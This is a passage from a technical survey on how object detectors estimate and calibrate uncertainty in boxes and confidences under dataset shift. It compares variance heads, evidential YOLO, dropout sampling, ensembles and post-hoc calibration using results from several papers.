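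The gap in training matters most under shift, because fog or blur may cause more of a detector's boxes to fall below an IoU of 0.5, where the spreads predicted by RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN are misleading.

### Whether the spread holds on shifted images

A variance head predicts the spread from the same features as the box, and training fits the spread only to the errors on the training images. The loss does not encourage a larger spread for unfamiliar images. If fog softens the outline of a car, the car's features may resemble those of blurred or distant cars in the training set, and the spread will rise as it should. A damaged sensor may produce features unlike any in training, and the spread could then take any value.

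The predicted spreads often grow under dataset shift. Harakeh and Waslander compared the entropy of false positives and found it lowest on COCO, higher on the shifted photographs and highest on those with only unknown classes. They conclude that variance heads capture dataset shift reliably with all three losses, but a figure caption in their appendix contradicts this for DETR trained with DMM, which did not distinguish the unknown-class images. The finding also concerns whole sets of detections, so it doesn't show that a single box can be judged by its spread. The calibration errors on Open Images suggest that the spreads often grew too little.

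Feng and colleagues got a more favourable result. When they ran their BDD100K detectors on two other driving datasets, KITTI and Lyft, the uncertainty scores for boxes hardly changed. On Lyft, the detector with a variance head had an mAP of 6.0, down from 41.1 on the same two classes in BDD100K. They suggest that the uncertainty scores were stable because they scored only boxes with an IoU of at least 0.7. The result therefore covers only boxes that were still accurate, where a warning matters least.

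*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test. It uses two 3D detectors trained on nuScenes, one with cameras and the other with lidar, and each predicts a spread for an object's position, size and heading. It reports the miscalibration area, which is the average gap, in percentage points, between how often a stated interval should contain the true value and how often it does. The corrupted results are averages over the ten corruptions of *MultiCorrupt* at three severities.

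| Input | Training loss | Position, clean / corrupted | Size, clean / corrupted | Heading, clean / corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | NLL | 4.4 / 5.1 | 4.6 / 6.2 | 11.4 / 12.5 |
| Cameras | energy score | 6.9 / 8.2 | 7.1 / 6.7 | 11.5 / 12.7 |
| Lidar | NLL | 4.7 / 6.4 | 4.6 / 6.3 | 14.6 / 16.3 |
| Lidar | energy score | 3.4 / 6.1 | 6.2 / 6.2 | 8.1 / 15.1 |

Corruption worsens ten of the twelve values, mostly by one or two points, but the heading error of the lidar detector trained with the energy score nearly doubles. The energy score also loses its clear advantage. NLL is better for position and size with cameras, while the energy score is better for position and heading with lidar. Developers therefore have reason to try both losses on their own detector.

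A simple baseline in the same experiments helps show whether the variance head reacts to corruption. The baseline ignores the image and sets the spread from the object's distance, using a separate rule for each class fitted to held-out clean data. On clean images, it does better on position than the camera detector's variance head, with a value of 2.4. Under corruption its value rises to 7.4, while that of the variance head trained with NLL rises only from 4.4 to 5.1. The variance head therefore seems to capture some of the extra position error. The evidence is weaker for size, where the baseline is still better with cameras (4.7 against 6.2) and about equal with lidar.

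A change of city seems to do more damage than corruption. When Beemelmanns and colleagues trained the camera detector on scenes from Boston and tested it in Singapore, the values were 10.1 for position and 11.8 for size, about twice those under corruption. They report no values for tests in Boston, so some of the difference may come from the smaller training set. These tests also leave out the worst boxes, because they score only detections whose centres lie close enough to a true object to count as correct.

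### Distributions instead of a single spread

Many current detectors predict more than one number for each edge. YOLOv8 divides the possible distance from a reference point to an edge into 16 bins and predicts a probability for each. The average of the bins, weighted by probability, gives the position of the edge, and the shape of the distribution measures uncertainty without an extra branch. Probability spread over many bins, rather than concentrated in one, indicates that the edge is unclear.

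*Ev-YOLO*, by Barbarit--Gaboriau, Laghmara and colleagues (2026), changes how YOLOv8 learns these distributions. The network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$ for each of the $K = 16$ bins, which gives the probabilities and an uncertainty $u$:

$$p_k = \frac{e_k+1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k+1) .$$

With no evidence, all bins are equally likely and $u$ is 1. With a total evidence of 144, $S$ is 160 and $u$ is 0.1, even if the evidence is split evenly between two bins. In principle, $u$ can therefore separate an edge that is ambiguous in a familiar way from one the network has learned nothing about. A penalty discourages evidence for wrong bins, but it must stay weak, because at full strength it flattened the distributions and training collapsed.

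The smallest YOLOv8 model was trained on KITTI and tested on two other driving datasets, nuScenes and MUSES, which includes severe weather. AUROC is the probability, in percent, that a wrong box has a higher uncertainty than a correct one, so 50 is chance.

| Measure | Detector | KITTI | nuScenes | MUSES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP50 | YOLOv8 | 91.0 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| AP50 | Ev-YOLO | 86.3 | 17.3 | 6.7 |
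| AUROC, entropy of the bins | YOLOv8 | 79.1 | 88.5 | 82.8 |
| AUROC, entropy of the bins | Ev-YOLO | 94.4 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| AUROC, uncertainty $u$ | Ev-YOLO | 93.1 | 93.5 | 95.3 |

Ev-YOLO separates wrong boxes from correct ones much better than YOLOv8 does, and its ranking improves under shift. Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues take this as a sign that uncertainty grows in unfamiliar conditions. But YOLOv8's ranking also improves, so part of the improvement probably comes from the datasets. Shifted images may produce more boxes that are badly wrong and therefore easy to identify. The uncertainty $u$, designed to reveal missing evidence, ranks boxes slightly worse than plain entropy, even on the shifted images. The method also lowers AP50 on KITTI by 4.7 points, although the paper describes accuracy as essentially unchanged.

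They also added increasing amounts of noise to the KITTI images and measured the average uncertainty at the labelled positions of objects. This uncertainty rose steadily as AP50 fell. Because the measurement uses labels, it doesn't depend on which objects the detector reports. A deployed detector has no such labels, so this doesn't solve the problem of missed objects.

Other recent detectors use different distributions. *RESFL* (2025) also builds on YOLOv8 but predicts four parameters for each coordinate and uses them to calculate how uncertain the mean itself is. *An Uncertainty-aware DETR Enhancement Framework for Object Detection* (2025) gives each box a single Gaussian over all coordinates, on the grounds that a separate spread for each side doesn't capture the uncertainty of the box as a whole.

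*RiO-DETRv2* (2026) predicts distributions for the edges and angle of rotated boxes. On DIOR-R, a set of aerial images, the shapes of these distributions rank boxes by error clearly better than chance. The paper also describes a case where high uncertainty is harmless. The angle becomes more uncertain the closer an object is to a square, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn. The IoU hardly changes, however, so a system that rejected boxes with uncertain angles would discard good detections of square objects.

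Such rankings can help a system choose which boxes to check first, but they don't show that a predicted spread is the right size. A car needs an accurate spread to calculate how many pixels to add around a pedestrian, and *Ev-YOLO* reports no measure of that accuracy for boxes on either shifted dataset.

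## Estimating uncertainty by dropout and ensembles

A variance head learns the usual size of errors on images like the training photographs, but it isn't trained to respond to unfamiliar images. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles are meant to do this. Both run several slightly different versions of a detector on the same image and use the disagreement between them to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which suitable training images would reduce.

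### Several runs, one box

The prediction formula in the first section averages over all network weights that are plausible given the training data. Both methods replace this integral with an average over a small number $T$ of weight settings:

$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, W_t) .$$

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles differ in where the settings $W_t$ come from. Dropout is a training technique that disables a random share of a network's units at each step, and developers normally switch it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so each run uses a different random part of one trained network. A deep ensemble is a set of separately trained copies of the network, which start from different random weights and receive the training images in different orders. Feng and colleagues report that five copies are enough in practice, while dropout usually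 takes 10 to 50 runs.

Suppose five runs put the left edge of a pedestrian at pixels 98, 101, 99, 103 and 99, and give the class "pedestrian" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. The combined detection has its left edge at pixel 100, with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, and a pedestrian probability of 0.8. Calculating the variances of both coordinates of a corner, and the covariance between them, gives that corner's covariance matrix in a probabilistic box.

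A spread estimated from only a few samples is imprecise. For $T$ independent Gaussian samples, the estimated standard deviation has a typical relative error of about $1/\sqrt{2(T-1)}$, which is 35% for five samples and 24% for ten.

Disagreement also covers only part of the uncertainty. If the edge of a coat is too dark to locate, all versions of the detector may agree on the same wrong position. Some detectors therefore combine sampling with a variance head. If run $t$ predicts the position $\mu_t$ with variance $\sigma_t^2$, and $\mu$ is the average position, the total variance is

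$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma_t^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\mu_t-\mu)^2 .$$

The first term is the average predicted variance and the second is the disagreement between versions. If the variance heads predict a spread of 5 pixels and the positions scatter by 2 pixels, the total spread is $\sqrt{25+4} = 5.4$ pixels. Sampling therefore changes the result little unless the positions scatter by about as much as the variance heads predict.

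### Grouping the boxes of one object

A detector returns its boxes in no fixed order, so a program must work out which boxes from different runs belong to the same object before averaging them.

*Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (Miller, Nicholson and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to apply Monte Carlo dropout to object detection. On one example image, a single run of the one-stage detector SSD gave 9 detections, and 42 runs with dropout gave 393. Miller and colleagues grouped boxes with an IoU of at least 0.95, which left 29 groups, then averaged the boxes and class probabilities in each group.

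Grouping that is too loose makes the spread too large. Suppose two pedestrians stand close together, with boxes 100 pixels wide whose left edges lie at pixels 100 and 130. The boxes have an IoU of 0.54, so a threshold of 0.5 would merge them. If each pedestrian has ten samples, the merged box has its left edge at pixel 115 and a spread of 15 pixels, even if the runs agreed on both pedestrians to within a pixel. Miller and colleagues found that even a threshold of 0.8 often merged different objects in crowded scenes.

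Strict grouping has the opposite effect. Two 100-pixel-wide boxes that differ only by a sideways shift of 2.6 pixels have an IoU of 0.95. If all boxes in a group must overlap that closely, their spread cannot exceed about 1.3 pixels. When the runs disagree by 20 pixels, the samples split into several groups, each with a tiny spread, and the output looks like several detections with low uncertainty instead of one with high uncertainty. Miller and colleagues accepted several groups per object because later steps can join groups more easily than separate wrongly merged boxes.

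This choice makes their results harder to interpret. They tested on 30,000 rendered indoor images that contained many unknown objects. At the settings that best balanced precision and recall, recall rose from 16.5% for ordinary SSD to 27.8% with 42 dropout runs. They attribute the gain to objects that a single run misses. But they count every group on a known object as a true positive. A detector that finds 4 of 10 objects and returns three groups for each would therefore have a recall of $12/(12+6) = 67\%$ instead of 40%. Some of the reported gain may come from such duplicates.

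In *Evaluating Merging Strategies for Sampling-based Uncertainty Techniques in Object Detection*, Miller, Dayoub and colleagues (2018) later compared many ways of grouping the boxes from 20 dropout runs of SSD. They measured how well the entropy of the averaged class probabilities separates correct detections from wrong ones. Their uncertainty error averages the share of correct detections that an uncertainty threshold rejects and the share of wrong detections that it accepts, using the threshold that minimizes this average. Perfect separation scores 0% and guessing scores 50%.

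| Grouping | Errors on known classes | Errors on everyday unknown objects | Errors on underwater images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one run of ordinary SSD) | 22.7 | 23.5 | 16.2 |
| IoU of at least 0.95 | 22.2 | 19.5 | 10.5 |
| IoU of at least 0.95 and same class | 21.6 | 17.8 | 9.9 |
| IoU of at least 0.9, same class, one box per run | 20.7 | 20.2 | 10.3 |
| Best one-to-one matching of boxes, same class | 20.1 | 21.1 | 10.8 |
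| Density of box corners, no threshold | 21.3 | 22.7 | 12.7 |

Requiring grouped detections to share a class helps because it keeps overlapping objects of different classes apart. The best grouping method overall (third row) reduces the error by about 6 points on unknown objects but by only 1 point on known classes. Dropout is therefore more useful here for recognising unfamiliar objects than for recognising when a car has been mislocated or misclassified, which is the kind of error that fog or darkness causes. Every method also looks better on the underwater images than on everyday photographs of unknown objects, and most robots will encounter everyday objects.

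The choice of grouping also affected the box spreads. With one-to-one matching or density grouping, many accurate boxes had a large spread because their group included a single stray box. With a fixed IoU threshold, accurate boxes always had a small spread, but so did some badly wrong boxes, as expected from the 1.3-pixel limit.

### Merging before or after duplicate removal

The methods above remove duplicate boxes within each run by non-maximum suppression (NMS), then group the remaining boxes across runs. Miller, Sunderhauf and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Sampling-based Probabilistic Object Detectors*, introduced a simpler approach for one-stage detectors. These detectors predict boxes at a fixed grid of positions, so the method can average the candidate boxes from each position across all runs without grouping them. It then applies NMS once, to the averaged boxes. In their tests,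 this approach performed about as well as earlier methods and had only one setting to choose.

Averaging the boxes predicted at the same grid position across runs can mix up objects. A position between two pedestrians might give a box around the left one in some runs and the right one in others, and the average would then fit neither. Averaging is harder for two-stage detectors because their proposed regions may also change from run to run.

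Feng and colleagues compared merging outputs before and after NMS, using an ensemble of five RetinaNets trained on BDD100K. Merging before NMS gave a slightly higher PDQ (33.2 against 32.5) and almost the same mAP, and it was faster, at 6.1 images per second against 3.4. There is little reason to merge after NMS with one-stage detectors.

It is less clear how to combine the boxes once they are grouped. *Assessing Box Merging Strategies and Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Multimodel Object Detection* (Roza et al., 2020) found that weighting boxes by their estimated variances was not significantly better than weighting them by confidence, although the variances predicted detection quality better than confidence did. The method of estimating the variances made a larger difference, which appeared in PDQ but not in mAP.

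Lyu and colleagues combined two different detectors and ran each three times with dropout. They kept the most confident box in each group, which scored better than averaging the boxes. They also set each corner's variance to 30% of the box's width or height, because this gave them a higher PDQ than calculating the covariance from the disagreement between runs.

### Stochastic-YOLO

*Stochastic-YOLO* (Azevedo, de Jong and colleagues, 2020) tested dropout more broadly under corruption and implemented it with much less computation. It inserted dropout layers into YOLOv3 only before the last two layers of each of the three heads. Everything up to the first dropout layer gives the same result in every run, so the detector calculates those features once, stores them, and repeats only the final layers ten times. It then averages the ten boxes at each grid position, applies NMS, and calculates the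 covariance of each corner from the ten samples.

With stored features, drawing ten samples takes two to three times as long as running ordinary YOLOv3 once, instead of ten times as long, and power consumption rises only slightly. Ordinary YOLOv3 needs 12 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card and 162 on a Jetson TX2, a small computer for robots. The dropout version would therefore need roughly 24 to 36 milliseconds on the graphics card and 320 to 490 on the Jetson.

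The shortcut limits the uncertainty the samples can capture, because all ten start from the same backbone features, even when noise has damaged them. The experiments with swapped parts also suggested that much of the performance loss under shift arises in the backbone. The copies in an ensemble have separate backbones, which can react differently to the same noise.

Azevedo and colleagues tested on COCO's 5,000 validation images and on copies altered by 14 of the 15 standard corruptions, each at five severities. They left out frosted-glass blur because it took too long to compute. For comparison, they trained an ensemble of five YOLOv3 models.

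The paper reports results under corruption as rPC, which it defines as the share of clean performance that remains, but the numbers look more like ordinary averages under corruption. At a confidence threshold of 0.1, YOLOv3 has a clean mAP of 34.4 and an rPC of 20.6. If rPC is a percentage, YOLOv3 keeps only 20.6% of its clean mAP, or about 7 AP, whereas the detectors that Michaelis and colleagues tested on COCO kept at least half. If rPC is an average, YOLOv3 keeps 60%, which is plausible. Reading rPC as an average is an inference, and it conflicts with a passage that calls an rPC of almost 70% for label quality a "relative performance". The table below uses this interpretation and a confidence threshold of 0.5. Spatial quality is the part of PDQ that rates box positions.

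| Detector | mAP, clean / corrupted | PDQ, clean / corrupted | Share of PDQ kept | Spatial quality, clean / corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 26.1 / 14.6 | 9.3 / 5.4 | 58% | 18.4 / 16.1 |
| 1% dropout | 26.0 / 14.6 | 16.0 / 9.5 | 60% | 37.4 / 34.5 |
| 10% dropout | 24.9 / 14.1 | 21.3 / 12.9 | 60% | 49.4 / 47.3 |
| 25% dropout | 22.7 / 12.9 | 20.3 / 12.5 | 61% | 45.8 / 45.0 |
| 25% dropout, trained further | 24.2 / 13.6 | 19.1 / 11.4 | 60% | 48.8 / 45.6 |
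| 75% dropout | 7.5 / 4.4 | 7.8 / 5.1 | 65% | 25.9 / 26.6 |
| 75% dropout, trained further | 17.8 / 10.1 | 15.2 / 9.5 | 63% | 52.3 / 50.0 |
| Ensemble of five | 26.0 / 14.1 | 19.5 / 11.5 | 59% | 49.2 / 48.6 |

With 25% dropout, PDQ more than doubles on clean images while mAP falls by 3.4 points. Under corruption, PDQ is 7.1 points higher than for YOLOv3, but almost all of this advantage was already present on clean images. If the dropout version had kept only 58% of its clean PDQ, as YOLOv3 does, it would still score 11.8 under corruption instead of 12.5. Azevedo and colleagues write that robustness more than doubled, which is true of PDQ under corruption but not of the share of clean PDQ that the detector keeps.

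Dropout compares slightly better at a confidence threshold of 0.1. On the same reading, YOLOv3 keeps 68% of its PDQ there, the ensemble 73% and the version with 25% dropout 76%.

### Where the higher PDQ comes from

Azevedo and colleagues scored ordinary YOLOv3 with a spread of zero, and almost any other spread would score better. With only 1% dropout, PDQ rises from 9.3 to 16.0 and mAP hardly changes. Ammirato and Berg's detector had a similar gain from a constant variance. Without a comparison with constant variance, the YOLOv3 results do not show that the dropout samples identify which boxes are uncertain.

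The results for different dropout rates suggest the same thing. Spatial quality is highest at a rate of about 10% and falls at lower and higher rates, as expected if the rate mainly controlled the overall size of the spread. Azevedo and colleagues compared the rates on the same COCO images they used for the final results, so the best rate may look slightly better than it would on new images.

Adding dropout to a finished network is also theoretically questionable, because the argument that dropout approximates an average over plausible weights applies to networks trained with dropout. YOLOv3 was not, so Azevedo and colleagues trained some versions for 50 more passes through the data with dropout. At a dropout rate of 75%, this doubled PDQ. At 25%, it raised mAP and spatial quality but lowered PDQ from 20.3 to 19.1. They recommend a low rate without further training, or a higher rate for developers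 who are able to do the training.

Dropout sampling does not stop the detector from missing objects in corrupted images. In the table, the version with 25% dropout loses less than a point of spatial quality from clean to corrupted images, and its label quality drops only from 70.2 to 67.7, but its PDQ falls by almost 40%. Both qualities are averages over detections that PDQ pairs with an object, so most of the drop in PDQ must come from missed objects and false detections. The uncertainty estimates for the paired detections stay about as good as before, while mAP falls by the same proportion as in ordinary YOLOv3.

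Dropout and the ensemble are about equally good in this experiment. At the 0.5 threshold, 10% dropout has a PDQ of 21.3 and the ensemble 19.5, while at 0.1 the ensemble is slightly ahead of the version with 25% dropout. Miller and colleagues, however, found in their 2019 benchmark that ensembles beat dropout with both SSD and Faster R-CNN. The detectors and dropout layers differ, so the two results are compatible, but neither justifies a general ranking. The ensemble does have a clear advantage in clean mAP, which it raises from 34.4 to 37.1 at the 0.1 threshold, whereas 25% dropout lowers it to 31.7.

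### From BDD100K to KITTI and Lyft

Feng and colleagues compared sampling with a variance head, which Azevedo and colleagues did not. They trained every version of RetinaNet on the 70,000 training images of BDD100K, then tested it on BDD100K, on 7,481 images from KITTI and on 5,000 from Lyft. Dropout used ten runs at a rate of 10%, and the ensembles had five members. The mAP columns cover cars and pedestrians, the two classes defined the same way in all three datasets. PDQ covers seven classes on BDD100K.

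| Version of RetinaNet | mAP, BDD100K | mAP, KITTI | mAP, Lyft | PDQ, BDD100K | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.6 | 37.1 | 5.3 | – | 22.0 |
| Dropout only | 40.5 | 37.0 | 5.2 | 18.2 | 2.5 |
| Variance head | 41.1 | 39.2 | 6.0 | 33.3 | 15.0 |
| Variance head and dropout | 40.4 | 38.9 | 6.0 | 32.3 | 2.6 |
| Variance head and ensemble, merged before NMS | 41.9 | 39.5 | 6.0 | 33.2 | 6.1 |
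| Variance head and ensemble, merged after NMS | 42.0 | 39.5 | 5.9 | 32.5 | 3.4 |

A variance head alone reaches a PDQ of 33.3, and neither dropout nor an ensemble improves on it. Dropout without a variance head reaches only 18.2. This helps reconcile the two studies. Sampling greatly raises PDQ when the detector has no other estimate of spread, as in Stochastic-YOLO, but adds nothing measurable once a variance head provides one.

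Dropout alone estimates the spread of the boxes poorly, with a negative log likelihood (NLL) of 2,807, compared with 15.3 for the variance head. For four coordinates, an NLL of 2,807 corresponds to a typical error nearly 40 times the estimated spread. A few boxes with almost no spread probably account for most of this NLL, because the same detector's box calibration error on BDD100K is about 0.04, as good as the best method's. Feng and colleagues merged these boxes after NMS, which leaves few boxes per group, and they note that a covariance calculated from few boxes is unreliable and sensitive to outliers.

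On Lyft, that low calibration error grew with the size of the shift. The two methods without a variance head (dropout alone and the scatter of duplicate boxes) had the worst calibration errors for boxes. Good calibration on ordinary images therefore did not predict good calibration on Lyft.

When the detector had a variance head, its box scores were as stable between datasets with sampling as without it. But these scores cover only accurate boxes, on which different versions of a detector should agree. They therefore leave out most cases where disagreement could serve as a warning.

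Feng and colleagues also calculated the uncertainty error, which does include wrong boxes, for all versions. The ensembles did about as well as a single detector with a variance head, while dropout did worse. For box spreads, the error stayed close to 48%, hardly better than guessing, for every method except one that merges overlapping boxes by their predicted variances. Sampling therefore did not help separate correct from wrong detections on either shifted dataset.

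Class probabilities were more sensitive to the shift. Compared with BDD100K, their NLL on correct detections improved on KITTI and worsened on Lyft for every version. Their calibration error rose by about the same amount on both datasets, so the probabilities were less reliable on KITTI despite the better NLL.

Feng and colleagues attribute the small benefit of sampling to the size of the training set. With 70,000 images, little uncertainty about the weights may remain, so all versions of the detector make similar predictions. This explanation is convincing for BDD100K but less so for Lyft, where the detectors evidently lack relevant training. The versions may make the same mistakes on Lyft because they all learned from the same images, with the same gaps.

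Dropout was also slower here than the ensembles because it needed ten runs instead of five. Storing features would help RetinaNet less than YOLOv3 if a larger share of RetinaNet's computation comes after the first dropout layer.

### Choosing between a variance head, dropout and an ensemble

Dropout and ensembles differ more clearly in training time than in benefits. Azevedo and colleagues trained YOLOv3 for 200 passes through COCO at 48 minutes each, about 160 hours on two graphics cards. Each of their five ensemble members took 35 minutes per pass on slightly faster cards, for a total of about 580 hours.

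| Method | Additional training | Memory for weights | Running time against an ordinary detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance head | training with a different loss | almost unchanged | about 1.5 times (RetinaNet) |
| Dropout in the last layers | none, or about 40 hours for YOLOv3 | unchanged | 2 to 3 times with stored features (YOLOv3) |
| Dropout without stored features | none, or as above | unchanged | 9 times (RetinaNet) to 10 times (YOLOv3) |
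| Ensemble of five | four more full trainings | five times | 4 to 7 times (RetinaNet with variance heads) |

A developer who can retrain the detector should start with a variance head. Feng and colleagues ran the only one of these studies that compared all three methods directly. They found that a variance head gave the best balance of speed and quality, and they concluded that the gains from sampling do not justify the extra computation. However, they tested only one detector design and one training set. Where training images are scarce, more uncertainty about the weights should remain, so sampling may help more.

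Dropout suits a detector that the developer cannot retrain, provided the last layers are accessible. The spread of the predictions depends strongly on the dropout rate, so the developer should tune the rate on images outside the test set. To justify the additional runs, this spread should also estimate uncertainty better than a constant spread or one proportional to box size.

An ensemble makes sense when higher accuracy is worth several times the computation, since it was the only sampling method that raised mAP. For video, *You can have your ensemble and run it too* (2023) proposes applying a different member of the ensemble to each frame and combining the predictions over the sequence. In tests on traffic signs, this gave the benefits of an ensemble with only one run per frame, although all members must still be trained and kept in memory. The tests involved classifying signs that a tracker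 had already cropped out. A detector would also have to match boxes between frames and distinguish disagreement between members from movement of the objects.

Another alternative estimates uncertainty from gradients inside a single network instead of from repeated predictions. *Gradient Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (Riedlinger, 2023) reports that this takes a similar number of calculations to dropout and ensembles. It avoids storing several networks, but it is still slow.

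## Calibrating confidence and box margins, and what shift does to them

A calibrated detector is right about as often as its confidences imply, and its box errors are about as large as its predicted spreads imply. Few detectors are calibrated after training alone. Developers can correct the confidences and spreads without changing the network by comparing its output with labelled images it was not trained on. A similar comparison gives a margin to add around each box so that it contains the object's true edges with a chosen probability. Both corrections assume that the images the detector sees in use resemble the labelled ones, so dataset shift can make them inaccurate.

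### Measuring the calibration of confidence

Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, define calibration through precision. Of all detections with a confidence of 0.8, 80% should have the right class and enough overlap with a true object. Their detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) sorts detections into $N$ bins and averages the gap between confidence and precision. In its simplest form, with bins based on confidence alone, it is

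$$\text{D-ECE} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{|I(n)|}{|D|}\,\bigl|\text{prec}(n)-\text{conf}(n)\bigr| ,$$

where $|I(n)|$ is the number of detections in bin $n$ and $|D|$ the number in the whole test set.

Suppose a bin holds 100 detections with a mean confidence of 0.8. On clean images, 80 of them are right, so the gap is 0. In fog, only 55 are right, so the gap is 0.25. If the foggy test set has 400 detections, this bin adds $0.25 \times 100/400 = 0.0625$ to D-ECE. Papers usually multiply the error by 100, which makes this 6.25 points.

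D-ECE treats a detection as simply right or wrong. The localisation-aware error (LaECE) of Oksuz and colleagues also takes account of how well the correct boxes fit. For each class $c$ it compares the mean confidence $\bar{p}$ in a bin with precision times the mean IoU of the correct boxes:

$$\text{LaECE}^c = \sum_{j=1}^{25} \frac{|D_j^c|}{|D^c|}\,\Bigl|\,\bar{p}_j^{\,c}-\text{prec}^c(j)\times\overline{\text{IoU}}^{\,c}(j)\Bigr| .$$

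The final score is the mean over classes, which stops frequent classes from dominating. If the correct boxes in the example have a mean IoU of 0.85 on clean images and 0.75 in fog, the products are 0.68 and 0.41, and the gaps are 0.12 and 0.39. The clean-image bin, which was perfectly calibrated by D-ECE, is overconfident by this measure. Unless every correct box fits exactly, no detector can score zero on both measures, so its user has to decide whether confidence should also reflect how well the box fits.

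Neither error includes missed objects. Küppers and colleagues point out that a missed object has no confidence, so with only the detector's output, one can calibrate against precision but not recall.

A low calibration error also doesn't make confidences informative. If 70% of a detector's detections are correct and every one has a confidence of 0.7, D-ECE is 0, although the confidences don't help separate correct detections from incorrect ones. Proper scoring rules penalise this lack of separation.

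Extra low-confidence detections make the calibration error look smaller. Oksuz and colleagues demonstrated this by adding dummy boxes, each one pixel in size with a confidence of 0. These boxes are certain to be wrong, so the gap between their confidence and their accuracy is 0. If ten real detections have an average gap of 0.2, adding 90 dummies lowers the error to 0.02, while AP stays the same. Oksuz and colleagues therefore discard low-confidence detections before measuring calibration.

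Small test sets, by contrast, inflate D-ECE. For a perfectly calibrated detector, chance alone produces an average gap of about 3 points in a bin of 100 detections at confidence 0.8, and about 12 points in a bin of 8, the smallest that Küppers and colleagues count. Shifted test sets are often smaller than ordinary ones, so part of a rise in D-ECE under shift may be noise.

D-ECE also depends on the IoU threshold for counting a box as correct. Küppers and colleagues measured a D-ECE of 19.2 for Faster R-CNN on COCO at a threshold of 0.6 and 32.5 at 0.75, because a stricter threshold lowers precision but doesn't change the confidences. The problem is worse for tiny objects. If a person is 6 pixels wide, a box 2 pixels too far to the side has an IoU of just 0.5. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), which studies tiny people in infrared drone images, therefore replaces IoU with a measure that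 does not depend on the object's size.

### Repairs after training

A repair after training is a function that turns the detector's confidence $p$ into a corrected one. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both change the log-odds of $p$. With $s(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns log-odds back into a probability, they are

$$p_{\text{temp}} = s\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right), \qquad p_{\text{Platt}} = s\!\left(a\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+b\right).$$

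Temperature scaling learns only $T$, while Platt scaling learns $a$ and $b$. A detector that is overconfident at every level needs the offset $b$, because any $T$ above 1 pulls all confidences towards 0.5 and so raises those below 0.5. For example, temperature scaling with $T = 6.9$ lowers the confidence of the foggy bin from 0.8 to 0.55, but it also raises a confidence of 0.2 to 0.45. Platt scaling with $a = 1$ and $b = -1.19$ also lowers 0.8 to 0.55, but it lowers 0.2 to 0.07.

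Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting function that never decreases, without assuming a fixed formula. Suppose equal numbers of detections at confidences 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 have precisions of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.60. Because precision falls between 0.6 and 0.7, isotonic regression assigns the average precision, 0.475, to both, and assigns 0.60 to 0.8. Histogram binning is simpler and replaces each confidence with the precision observed in its bin.

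These repairs work well on images like those used to fit them. Küppers and colleagues fitted them on 70% of COCO's validation images and tested them on the rest. Histogram binning lowered Faster R-CNN's D-ECE from 19.2 to 0.9, and Platt scaling lowered it to 1.3. They did not test the repairs on shifted images.

Recalibrating confidences with a function that never decreases hardly changes the order of the detections, so AP stays almost the same. But it changes how many detections pass a given confidence threshold, so the user must choose the threshold again.

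Recalibrating on confidence alone can leave opposite errors in different groups of boxes. Küppers and colleagues also measured D-ECE with bins for box width and height. For SSD, Platt scaling reduced this error only from 11.4 to 10.7, although it lowered the ordinary D-ECE to 1.3. Methods that also used box size lowered the size-binned error to as little as 4.7. They found that another detector's errors similarly depended on box position and were largest near the image border, where a pedestrian may step into the road.

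Such hidden errors can appear when the mix of objects changes. Suppose a detector is right for 90% of large boxes and 65% of small ones when its confidence is 0.8. If 60% of the boxes are large, the average is 80% and the detector looks calibrated. At a site where only 20% are large, the average drops to 70%, although the detector's accuracy at each size has not changed.

### Losses added during training

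Another way to calibrate a detector is to add a term to the training loss that penalises a mismatch between confidence and accuracy. Munir and others proposed such a loss in 2022, known as TCD. They had found detectors poorly calibrated on both ordinary and shifted images, according to Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors*. TCD is the average of two terms:

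$$L_{\text{TCD}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(L_{\text{cls}} + L_{\text{det}}\right).$$

Beemelmanns and colleagues describe $L_{\text{cls}}$ as aligning the class confidences as a whole, and $L_{\text{det}}$ as aligning each detection's confidence with how well the detection fits its object.

Several later losses had the same goal. *Cal-DETR* (2023), a method for transformer detectors, includes a loss that mixes the outputs for several classes and sets the target for the true class below 1, which discourages extreme confidences. It reported a D-ECE 3.4 points lower than TCD's on ordinary images and 1.5 points lower on shifted ones. *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection* (2023) reported improvements under every shift it tested, including 2.9 points for a detector trained on computer-generated street scenes and tested on Cityscapes.

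*On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) argues that flawed comparisons made these losses look better than they are. Papers usually measured D-ECE on detections with a confidence above 0.3 but AP on the 100 most confident detections per image, so the two scores described different outputs. The ranking also depended on the threshold, as Cal-DETR beat temperature scaling at 0.3 but lost to it at every other threshold tested.

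Earlier papers had also put post-hoc calibration at a disadvantage by fitting it on a different dataset from the test images. They fitted temperature scaling on Objects365 for detectors trained and tested on COCO. Kuzucu and colleagues repeated this with isotonic regression on Deformable DETR, a later version of DETR. Its D-ECE on COCO was 12.8 without post-hoc calibration, 14.2 with calibration fitted on Objects365, and 1.3 with calibration fitted on separate COCO images.

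Some baseline detectors had also been undertrained. On Cityscapes, Deformable DETR had a D-ECE of 13.8, against 8.4 for Cal-DETR. When Kuzucu and colleagues trained both detectors for longer and on larger images, Deformable DETR did better, with 2.9 against 4.0 for Cal-DETR.

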